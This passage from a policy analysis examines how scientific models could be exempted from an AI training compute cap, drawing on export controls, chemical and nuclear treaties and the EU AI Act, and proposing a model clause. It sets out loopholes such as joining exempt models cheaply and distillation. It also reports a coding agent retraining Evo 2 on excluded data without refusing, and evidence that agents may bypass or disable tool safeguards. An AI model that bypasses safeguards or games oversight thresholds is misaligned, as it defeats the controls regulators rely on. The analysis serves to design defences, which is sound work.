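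Ownership was another weak point. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS replied that the licence requirement had existed since 2023. The requirement applies based on where the parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the chips go (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

BIS moved to close the remote-access gap on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance,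 counted across linked data centres. This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

or about 760 H100s. At half that speed, a customer just below the threshold could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, in 31 days. Suppliers may find the threshold practical, but a compute cap at that level would need a much lower one.

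Two features of the rule are worth copying. First, it covers later changes of use, so a data centre that acquires chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. This applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Second, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products to shoppers or posts to users of social media, from the licence requirement. BIS does not consider them an equal threat to national security. A scientific exemption from a compute cap would work in a similar way and create the same problem for inspectors. The chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, so somebody has to confirm what the customer is doing.

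Some chip licences also attach conditions to the trained model. Since January 2026, certain sales to China have required verification that neither the recipient of the chips nor any cloud customer will pass weights trained on them to users not disclosed to BIS, according to Fenwick. The Federal Register (2026) also lists a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, customer screening, and independent laboratory testing before export. Applicants must also name remote users based in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

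Governments can also use end-user controls as bargaining chips. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended the extension two months later under a trade deal in which China paused new controls on rare earths. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the suspension covered affiliates of listed companies from every country, not just China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A treaty that relied on one government's list of trusted users would be exposed to the same kind of bargaining.

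### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, lets the convention cover chemicals that are not on its lists. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, was already illegal as a weapon, although the member states did not add that family of chemicals to the lists until 2019.

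Routine inspections depend mainly on those lists. For the most dangerous chemicals, in Schedule 1, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare it or accept routine inspections under the convention. A facility that makes more than that for those purposes needs government approval, must be declared, and may produce no more than 10 kilograms a year. The 100-gram limit spares research laboratories paperwork and lets inspectors concentrate on places that could supply an army, although 100 grams of a nerve agent could still kill many people.

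When a rule depends on purpose, people can disagree about which purposes are legitimate. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some uses of chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed for years over whether those uses included such gases. In 2021, a majority of the voting member states decided that they did not.

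A compute law can borrow the convention's separation of the prohibition from the inspections. It can ban deliberately building a model of any size to design weapons, and use a compute threshold only to determine who must file plans. The convention's phrase about types and quantities is just as useful, because an inspector can ask whether a project's data and compute fit its stated purpose. For example, a weather laboratory that wants ten trillion tokens of text would have to explain why it needs them.

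The small-quantity provision is less useful in rules against misuse. The 2022 toxicity demonstration needed only about 10^16 FLOP, far less than any exemption for small runs would allow. Such an exemption makes more sense in rules against loss of control, where the concern is large general-purpose models, and compute thresholds already exempt small runs.

### Enriched uranium and the arrival of substitutes

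Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At high enough enrichment it can fuel a nuclear bomb. It has also fuelled civilian research reactors and been used in the targets that producers irradiate to make molybdenum-99, the source of a tracer used in most nuclear medicine scans. The United States exported it for both civilian uses for decades, and in 1978 began a programme to develop low-enriched replacements.

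Under a 1992 law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could license a shipment of highly enriched uranium only if the reactor had no usable low-enriched fuel or target, the recipient promised to switch once one became available, and the US government was actively developing one. In 2005, after lobbying by the isotope industry, Congress relaxed these conditions for medical isotope producers in five countries. The later American Medical Isotopes Production Act set an end date for exports to such producers, which the government could postpone if supplies were short. The government postponed it once, then certified in December 2021 that producers could meet patients' needs without highly enriched uranium. The ban on exporting the uranium for medical isotope production took effect the next month.

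Promises to switch to less enriched fuel are weaker without a supplier who can refuse the next shipment. Germany's FRM II research reactor near Munich started up in 2004 with highly enriched fuel, over US objections. Its operating licence required it to switch to less enriched fuel by the end of 2010. The authorities extended the deadline to 2018, which the operator also missed.

The 1992 conditions would suit an exemption for weather models above a compute cap. The regulator would approve a large run only if no model below the cap could do the same job, so the exemption would shrink as methods improved. Such improvement is realistic, since the most efficient model from Subramanian and colleagues matched GraphCast with less than a tenth of the compute. The regulator would need independent evaluators and a fixed set of forecasting tests. Otherwise, a laboratory could always claim that its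 larger model was better in some way the tests missed.

### The EU AI Act's research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for either exemption, without applying, and the authorities can challenge the decision later.

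The word "sole" makes the first exemption narrow. AIFS, the learned model behind some of Europe's daily weather forecasts, would not qualify, because ECMWF uses it to provide a public service. It avoids the duties for general-purpose models only because it doesn't meet the definition of one. The research exemption therefore excludes one of the most useful and least dangerous scientific models, but might cover a large language model that a company uses only for its own experiments. Legal scholars have also criticised the exemption because companies could present commercial development as research.

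It is also unclear when publishing a model's weights counts as placing the model on the market under the Act. A free model can count if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that posts weights to attract customers is probably doing that. A university that posts similar weights with a scientific paper has a better argument that it is not, although users can do the same things with either set of weights.

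A compute cap cannot use the exclusion in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which covers work done before a model reaches the market. Training always takes place before that point, so the exclusion would exempt every run the cap is meant to stop. It works in the Act because most of the Act's duties concern the supply and use of AI, although the duty to notify the Commission of a run above 10^25 FLOP can apply well before release.

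### Open weights in the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025 the United States tried to control the export of model weights directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Published weights were exempt because the export regulations don't cover published technology.

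BIS justified the rule partly on the grounds that models trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences might help non-experts make weapons. But it did not adopt the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models. Training the larger version of Evo 2 took less than a fortieth of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule would not have covered any known specialised model of the kind BIS described.

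According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the exemption also covered closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would start there instead of at 10^26. This makes sense for similar models, since there is little point in controlling a weaker version of something anyone can download. But a published language model is no substitute for a smaller protein model, so a biological threshold should not rise whenever somebody publishes a larger language model.

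Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a model derived from published weights came under control only if its further training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute behind the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. A developer could therefore have taken an open language model, trained it on biological data with 2 × 10^25 operations, almost nine times the total used to train the larger Evo 2, and exported the result without a licence under this control. Developers could classify their own models, consult technical opinions from government bodies or ask BIS for a decision. The rule also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if they were helping to train a covered model for a customer headquartered in certain countries.

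BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not, and relied on older powers instead. In a policy statement issued the same day, BIS warned that general controls on dangerous end uses could apply to chips used for training AI (Reed Smith, 2025). A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. BIS formally rescinded it and removed the classification for model weights in November 2026, 18 months after promising not to enforce the rule. A treaty should specify how its exemptions and limits end, so that officials cannot suspend them just by making an announcement.

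### Comparing the exemptions

| Exemption | What triggers it | Who checks | Can the government withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fundamental research | Intention to publish | Researchers, with BIS able to investigate | It ends if the researchers restrict the results |
| Wassenaar and EU basic research | Aim of the work | Researchers and the national authority | The authority can demand a licence before a transfer |
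| US licences for advanced chips | User, use and sometimes quantity | Exporters, data centres and BIS | Yes, and a change of use can require a new licence |
| General purpose criterion | Peaceful purpose, with matching types and quantities | Governments, and inspectors for listed chemicals | It ends when the purpose changes |
| Small laboratories under the chemical convention | Less than 100 grams a year | No routine international checks | Only by changing the treaty |
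| US exports of enriched uranium | Civilian purpose and no substitute | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes, at the next shipment |
| EU AI Act research exemption | Sole purpose of research | Developers, with later checks by authorities | It ends when the model serves another purpose |
| Open weights in the diffusion rule | Publication | Developers, with BIS on request | Not in practice, once people have copies |

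The uranium rule is the best model for a compute cap, because it requires an official decision for each shipment and the permission narrows as alternatives appear. The general purpose criterion is better suited to prohibiting misuse. Publication is the worst basis for an exemption, since it makes a model harder to control and doesn't show whether the model is narrow. Exemptions that rely on researchers' own judgement are easy to administer and suit a reporting threshold, where officials can correct a mistake later. They are too weak for a cap, which has to be enforced before training begins.

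### Where the analogy fails

Most export controls regulate the movement of something that already exists. The exclusion for fundamental research lets a scientist send results abroad, but other laws determine whether the scientist may do the experiment. A compute cap, by contrast, restricts making the model, so a developer who qualifies for a research exclusion under export law isn't automatically entitled to an exemption from a cap.

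Physical goods also give a regulator repeated chances to intervene. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, and inspectors can weigh what remains. Chips stay in a building, draw power and eventually wear out. A trained model needs no further supplies, and copying it costs almost nothing. The parameters of the larger Evo 2 take up about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so they fit on a memory card. Limiting the quantity of weights makes no sense, because one copy can produce any number of others.

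A purpose declared before training also does not bind later users. After the release of Evo 1, for example, other people soon trained it on the kinds of virus genomes that its developers had left out. The developers' declaration would have been accurate, and an inspector would have been right to approve the run. The licence conditions that Fenwick describes are meant to solve this by applying to each new user of the weights. They work only if every holder obeys them, and a single leak gives the weights to people who never agreed to the conditions.

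A regulator therefore has the most control during training, when the work still needs many identifiable chips. Control can continue afterwards if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, as with the two larger versions of ESM3. The developer can then refuse a dangerous request, cut off a user, or close the service if the regulator withdraws permission. But scientists would lose the freedom to inspect and adapt the model, which is much of the reason for exempting research.

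## Writing the exemption and checking it for loopholes

A law can exempt some scientific models from a compute cap in four ways. It can define a category of models that the cap does not cover, set a higher limit for a named field, refer to a public list of approved model types, or require a licence for each training run. The choice determines who decides whether a model qualifies and how much anyone checks before training starts.

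### Four legal forms

When the law defines which models are exempt, developers can conclude that their model qualifies and start training without an official decision, though a regulator or court may later disagree. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act works this way. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "scientific research and development", although it contrasts such work with product-oriented research. A company that trains a large language model purely as an experiment may qualify if the phrase means research into AI, but probably does not if it means science done with the help of AI.

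This form requires little paperwork from researchers, but they bear the risk of misreading the law. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing a model alongside a paper may void the Act's research exemptions, and that researchers face "a maze of exceptions". A researcher who wrongly assumes an exemption applies can still carry out the duties they missed under the Act, but would have trained an illegal model under a cap.

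A higher compute threshold for a named field at least limits the damage when a model is misclassified. The legislature chooses the field and the number, and the developer declares the model's field, data and estimated compute. The usual failure is a label that covers too much. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for biology and drug discovery, as the company's first "domain-specific" frontier model. It comes with a plugin that connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in a biology benchmark, so the two are not very different even within the field. A model that can plan work across dozens of tools is a poor candidate for a threshold meant for narrow models, even if its developer calls it domain-specific.

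With a public list, an expert body decides in advance which types of model qualify, and the developer shows that a planned model matches an entry. The nearest existing proposal is the list of approved techniques in the MIRI draft treaty, but that list covers methods such as network designs and training algorithms. A developer could use the same approved method to train a weather model or a chatbot, so a list for exemptions would have to describe the model's outputs and training data. Researchers whose models match an entry lose little time, but others have to wait for the list to change. For example, an entry for models of the atmosphere would not cover the newer versions of Europe's AIFS forecasting model, which also predict the ocean surface.

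Requiring a licence for each training run gives the regulator the most information. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require approval before training. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see all the code and data. Scher and colleagues would have the treaty's technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, so that developers could make them without reapplying. The body could also request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. This scrutiny delays research and exposes unpublished work. If there are more applications than the staff can review, inspectors will either create a queue or approve runs without reading the applications properly.

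| Form | Who decides | What the developer must show | Cost to researchers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The developer, subject to later challenge | Nothing in advance | Little paperwork, much legal uncertainty | Developers stretch a vague term |
| Higher limit for a field | The legislature sets it and the developer applies it | Field, data and estimated compute | A short declaration | The label covers general models |
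| Public list | An expert body | A match with a listed type | Low for listed types, a long wait for new ones | The list falls behind the science |
| Licence for each run | The regulator or inspectors | Code, data, compute and purpose | Delay and disclosure | Queues, hasty approvals or political vetoes |

### Five test cases

The following test assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP with approval required from 10^22, as in the MIRI draft. Each form gets wording of a kind that legislators or treaty drafters have already used or could easily adopt:

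- **Definition:** the cap does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research.
- **Higher limit:** models trained primarily on weather or biological data may use up to 10^25 FLOP.
- **List:** it includes forecasting models that output only physical quantities on a map, and protein models that output only sequences and structures.
- **Licence:** inspectors may approve a run above the cap if they judge the model to be narrow and safe.

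| Case | Definition | Higher limit | List | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model just above 10^24 FLOP | Banned if it serves the public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if inspectors agree |
| Language model at 10^25 FLOP with a minority of protein data | May be exempt | Banned | Banned | Refused |
| Exempt protein model later joined to a language model | No check | No check | No check | No check |
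| Small molecule generator, 10^19 FLOP | Below the cap | Below the cap | Below the cap | Below the cap |
| General agent that operates exempt tools | No check | No check | No check | No check |

In the first two rows, the definition repeats the errors of the AI Act's research exemption: it fails to exempt a public weather service and may exempt a company's experimental language model. A definition based on outputs would correct both errors, so they are only partly due to the form of the exemption and partly due to its wording. The other three forms handle these cases well if somebody checks the developer's account of the data.

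The molecule generator uses a thousandth of the compute at which approval is required, so exempting it from the cap has no effect. The danger is an exemption that covers too many duties. If the law is written so that it "does not apply" to drug-discovery models, instead of only lifting the cap for them, it may also free a toxicity model from misuse rules that apply at any size.

The joined model gets past all four forms. Suppose a laboratory lawfully trains a protein model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP under an exemption, and a company lawfully trains a language model with 8 × 10^23. A third developer connects the two networks and trains them together briefly, with 10^21 FLOP, so that the language model can use what the protein model has learned. That last run is a thousandth of the cap and below the approval tier, so nobody examines the combined model, even though no exemption was written for it.

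In the agent case, there may be no new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that they all depend on training compute, and that none creates a duty based on inference, the computation used to run a trained model.

### Agents that operate exempt tools

An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it plan, run programs and carry out a task over many steps. Many biological tools are hard to use without an agent, because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the inputs, write code and interpret the output. Agents can increasingly do this work.

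Testing each model separately can miss what the two can do together. Testers mostly check whether a language model gives users dangerous knowledge, while for a protein model they may check what an expert could design with it. Suppose the language model cannot design proteins well and the protein model is too hard for a beginner to use. Each may pass its own test, yet a beginner with both has an agent with the skill to use the protein model, which supplies the designs. The Frontier Model Forum made the same general point in July 2026, warning that the combination may have abilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate either part alone, and that it could also help sophisticated attackers design and optimise more advanced biological threats.

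In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by GovAI in April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black distinguish between using a biological model, modifying one, and building a new one. To test modification, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a commercial coding agent to retrain Evo 2 on a kind of data that its developers had excluded for safety. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The retrained model became better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on sequences it had not seen was not statistically significant.

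The experiment was a demonstration. It doesn't measure how much agents help, because it had no comparison group, Lukosiute knew how to train AI models, and other researchers had already published useful code. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the retrained model low because better public models exist. But the cost matters for a compute rule. At the MIRI team's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, $760 buys less than 10^21 FLOP, which is under a tenth of the amount that would require approval.

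Agents may also make it easier to build tools from scratch. Righetti and colleagues note that three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 today, whereas the experimental data behind it cost around $12 billion to collect. If new harmful abilities also need costly experimental data, better coding agents will not be enough to produce them. Righetti and colleagues think this is likely but uncertain, and they recommend controls on new hazardous datasets and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

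Some tools can keep the exemption even though agents can operate them. An agent that runs a weather model, for example, still only produces a forecast. For tools in hazardous fields, the agent's developer should test the agent and the tool together before offering the connection to users. The Frontier Model Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, logs and human review for the riskier uses. It also reports experimental evidence that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them. Monitoring has to follow the agent's actions across several tools, since each request may look harmless on its own.

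These are suggestions from an industry body whose members build the agents, and they would work better as legal duties. Teran's interviews suggest that existing safeguards often block legitimate research, so an authorisation scheme needs a quick route for recognised laboratories. A scheme run by agent companies would also miss people who run an open model on their own machines, so physical controls such as DNA screening are more dependable.

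### Counting reused weights and limiting later training

The simplest answer to the joined model is to count the compute behind every network that goes into it. The European Commission does this when it calculates cumulative compute for the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. If a developer merges or averages the weights of existing models, or uses them as a starting point, the compute that produced those weights goes into the new total. In the example above, the total becomes

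(3 × 10^24) + (8 × 10^23) + 10^21 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

or nearly four times the cap, where a count of the last run alone gives a thousandth of it. The Commission does not apply this rule to its lower threshold of 10^23, so a drafter who copies the guidelines needs to choose the right definition.

Article IV of the MIRI draft applies its limits to each training run and has no rule for adding up the compute behind reused weights. This gap isn't limited to scientific models. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a model can gain advanced abilities while its counted training stays below a threshold. The model can build on a smaller trained model, reuse parts of other models, be expanded from a smaller network, or use more compute when it answers. A cumulative count of training compute covers the first three methods but not the last, which involves no training.

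Counting reused weights will sometimes overstate the danger. A large weather model adds nothing to a language model's ability to plan or write code, but the combined total could put a harmless product over the cap. Developers can usually avoid this by keeping the networks separate and having the language model call the weather model as a tool. In a hazardous field, separating the networks still leaves an agent that can use the specialist model as a tool, so the duty to test combinations has to apply to both arrangements.

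The exemption needs a separate rule for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. That may be reasonable for a reporting threshold, but the smaller model could acquire more general ability than its own compute suggests. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft would let people keep using these models, so they would remain available to distill from. An exemption for science can avoid this problem by excluding any model that learns from the outputs of a general-purpose model.

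Developers who download a model may not know how much compute was used to train it. When that figure is unknown, the Commission lets a company that modifies the model compare the compute used for its modification with a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an exemption, it is safer to presume that training the undocumented weights used the whole allowance. The developer can then find the documentation, choose another model or train from scratch.

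Limits on later training cannot depend on compute alone, because the run that joined the two networks and the retraining of Evo 2 both used far less compute than any practical threshold. Anyone who wants to train an exempt model on data from outside its field, or together with another model's weights, should need permission, however small the run. A weather centre that updates its model with last year's observations would not need it. This rule is enforceable against laboratories and companies, but hardly against an individual who has downloaded the weights. In a hazardous field, therefore, the developer of an exempt model should keep the weights private and verify who uses the model.

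### Tests, ceilings and withdrawal

An exemption for narrow models should end if the model turns out not to be narrow. Testers therefore have to remove any filters and look for abilities outside the declared field. A developer should not earn an exemption by promising to hide a model's general abilities, just as the Commission does not let a developer escape classification as a systemic risk by promising safeguards.

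MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* lists subjects that may make an AI dangerous sooner than others, including programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory. MIRI admits this list is a guess, but it gives testers of a chemistry or biology model a starting point for deciding what to test. The note also advises against training a biology-only model directly on current biology papers, because they often refer to the wider world. For a weather model that cannot accept questions, checking the inputs and outputs will mostly settle whether it qualifies for the exemption.

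Inspectors should examine copies saved during training, as the MIRI draft allows, and stop the run if they find something unexpected. Testing only the finished model would be too late to enforce a cap. Inspectors can also audit the data and rerun short stretches of training to confirm that the developer is training the model it described.

Exempt models also need a compute ceiling, because both the prediction before training and the tests may be wrong. If the cap is 10^24 for other models and the ceiling is 10^25 for exempt ones, a wrongly exempted model can use at most ten times the compute the cap allows. Algorithmic progress, estimated at a factor of three a year, would produce the same gain in about two years. The error would be serious, but much smaller than it could be under an exemption with no limit.

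Better methods are also a reason for expiry dates, since they allow more capable models under a fixed limit each year. LawAI, in comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, recommends periodic reviews, a statement of the law's purpose, and a designated body with the information and expertise to make updates. Expiry should affect only new training. Otherwise, a forecasting service's existing model might become illegal because a committee missed a deadline.

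A regulator also has to be able to act between reviews. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A regulator could use the same power to suspend an exemption. The Commission's procedure for systemic risk is a useful model for withdrawing an individual exemption. The Commission can reverse a decision that favoured the developer if the facts change substantially or if the information was seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The developer can see the file and respond before the Commission rejects its arguments, and the Commission must give reasons.

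The exemption is simple to withdraw during training, because the operator can stop the run and secure the weights. Withdrawing it after the weights are published accomplishes little, so the out-of-field tests have to come before release.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a list with a licence. The list lets scientists know in advance which types of model can qualify, and the licence lets inspectors check each run. The clause assumes a general cap of 10^24 FLOP, and all its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

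1. **Permission.** A developer may train a model with more than 10^24 but no more than 10^25 FLOP if the model belongs to a type listed in the Annex and the regulator has approved the run in writing.
2. **Annex.** Each entry states the permitted outputs and training data. No entry may include a model that generates general text, computer code, or images or video on request. No entry may permit data that the responsible authority lists as hazardous biological or toxicity data.
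3. **Application.** The developer must provide the training code, a list of all training data, an estimate of compute, and evidence from smaller models that the larger one is likely to do its job better. The regulator must decide within 60 days and give reasons.
4. **Other data and models.** Training on data outside the Annex entry must stay below 10^22 FLOP in total. The developer may not use the weights or outputs of a general-purpose model.
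5. **Combined models.** Anyone who builds a model from weights trained under this article must count all the compute behind every set of weights in it. Unless the new model also qualifies under this article, the general cap applies to the total.
6. **Later training.** Anyone who trains an approved model on data outside its Annex entry, or together with another model's weights, must first obtain permission, whatever the amount of compute.
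7. **Tests.** Independent testers must examine the model during and after training, with filters removed, for abilities outside its field. The developer may not release it before they finish. In biological fields, the developer must keep control of the weights and verify users.
8. **Agents.** A company that connects a general-purpose agent to an approved biological model must test the two together and keep records of the agent's actions.
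9. **Expiry and withdrawal.** An approval lapses if training does not start within a year. An Annex entry lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it, without affecting models already trained. The regulator may suspend a run immediately if the developer breaks a condition or the model shows abilities outside its field, and must hear the developer within 30 days.
10. **Other duties.** This article lifts only the general compute cap.

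The planned 13-billion-parameter version of the AERIS weather model is a good test of the exemption. At about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it is over the cap but within the ceiling. If the Annex has an entry for models that predict physical quantities in the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land from listed archives, AERIS matches it, because it predicts such quantities and is trained on the public ERA5 archive. It also complies with the ban on using general-purpose models, because it uses parts of Llama 3's design but not its trained weights.

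The requirement for evidence from smaller models is harder to meet. The published forecasts all come from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, so they can't show whether larger versions do better. The laboratory could train an intermediate version with a few times 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap, and compare the two on a fixed set of forecasts. If the intermediate version did no better than the smaller one, the regulator would have good reason to refuse the exemption, and the laboratory would avoid spending most of a week on one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

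If the results were good, the laboratory might still have to wait 60 days for permission to do about a week of training. That delay matters, although large projects usually apply for computing time months in advance and could file both applications together. After training, testers would confirm that the model cannot take instructions or produce anything except weather data, and the laboratory could then publish it.

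Suppose a company wanted to merge AERIS with a language model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The merged model would generate text, so it could not qualify for the exemption, and the cap would prohibit it because the combined training compute would be 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company could still build a chatbot that runs AERIS as a separate program and explains the forecast. Because AERIS is not a biological model, the clause would not require tests of that combination.

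### Whether exemptions should exist at all

Critics of exemptions want a cap that anyone can understand and check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". Part of his argument is that China needs to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. Each exemption would require one government to trust another's account of what a very large training run is for. Yudkowsky considered an exception for models trained solely on biology and biotechnology, without internet text, and not trained far enough to start talking or planning. But he would drop even that if it complicated the ban at all.

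The complaint fairly describes the clause above, which needs ten paragraphs, an annex, independent testers and a regulator able to read training code, all to allow a few models. A flat cap that stopped those models too would need only one sentence. Exemptions also tend to attract lobbying. Isotope producers, for example, persuaded Congress to relax its limits on uranium exports. And allowing some training runs above the cap would give the owners of large clusters a reason to keep them ready for training.

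Defenders reply that a cap has to last for years, perhaps decades, and that governments will repeal one that blocks new medicines or better storm warnings, ending the protection it provides. LawAI considers compute thresholds an effective first filter, but thinks they work best alongside carve-outs, exemptions and several tiers of duties. Scher and colleagues say their treaty tries to balance political viability against effectiveness. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable inspections to raise political support by letting permitted work continue.

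No government has enforced a compute cap, so nobody knows whether exemptions would prolong one or weaken it. Defenders of exemptions seem right that they would prolong a cap that visibly stops useful work, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would not yet stop much. The model behind Europe's daily AI weather forecasts was trained with less than a hundredth of that amount. The stronger examples of work the cap would stop are in biology, where the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 already exceed it, and these models also need the most careful checks. If the cap falls to 10^23 FLOP to keep up with better methods, many more laboratories will have a reason to oppose it.

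A treaty could therefore adopt the procedure from the start and keep the Annex short. Earth-system models could be the only entry until another field showed that it needed to exceed the cap. Adding an entry would require a public decision with an expiry date, though this would not satisfy a critic who thinks that any exception leads to more.
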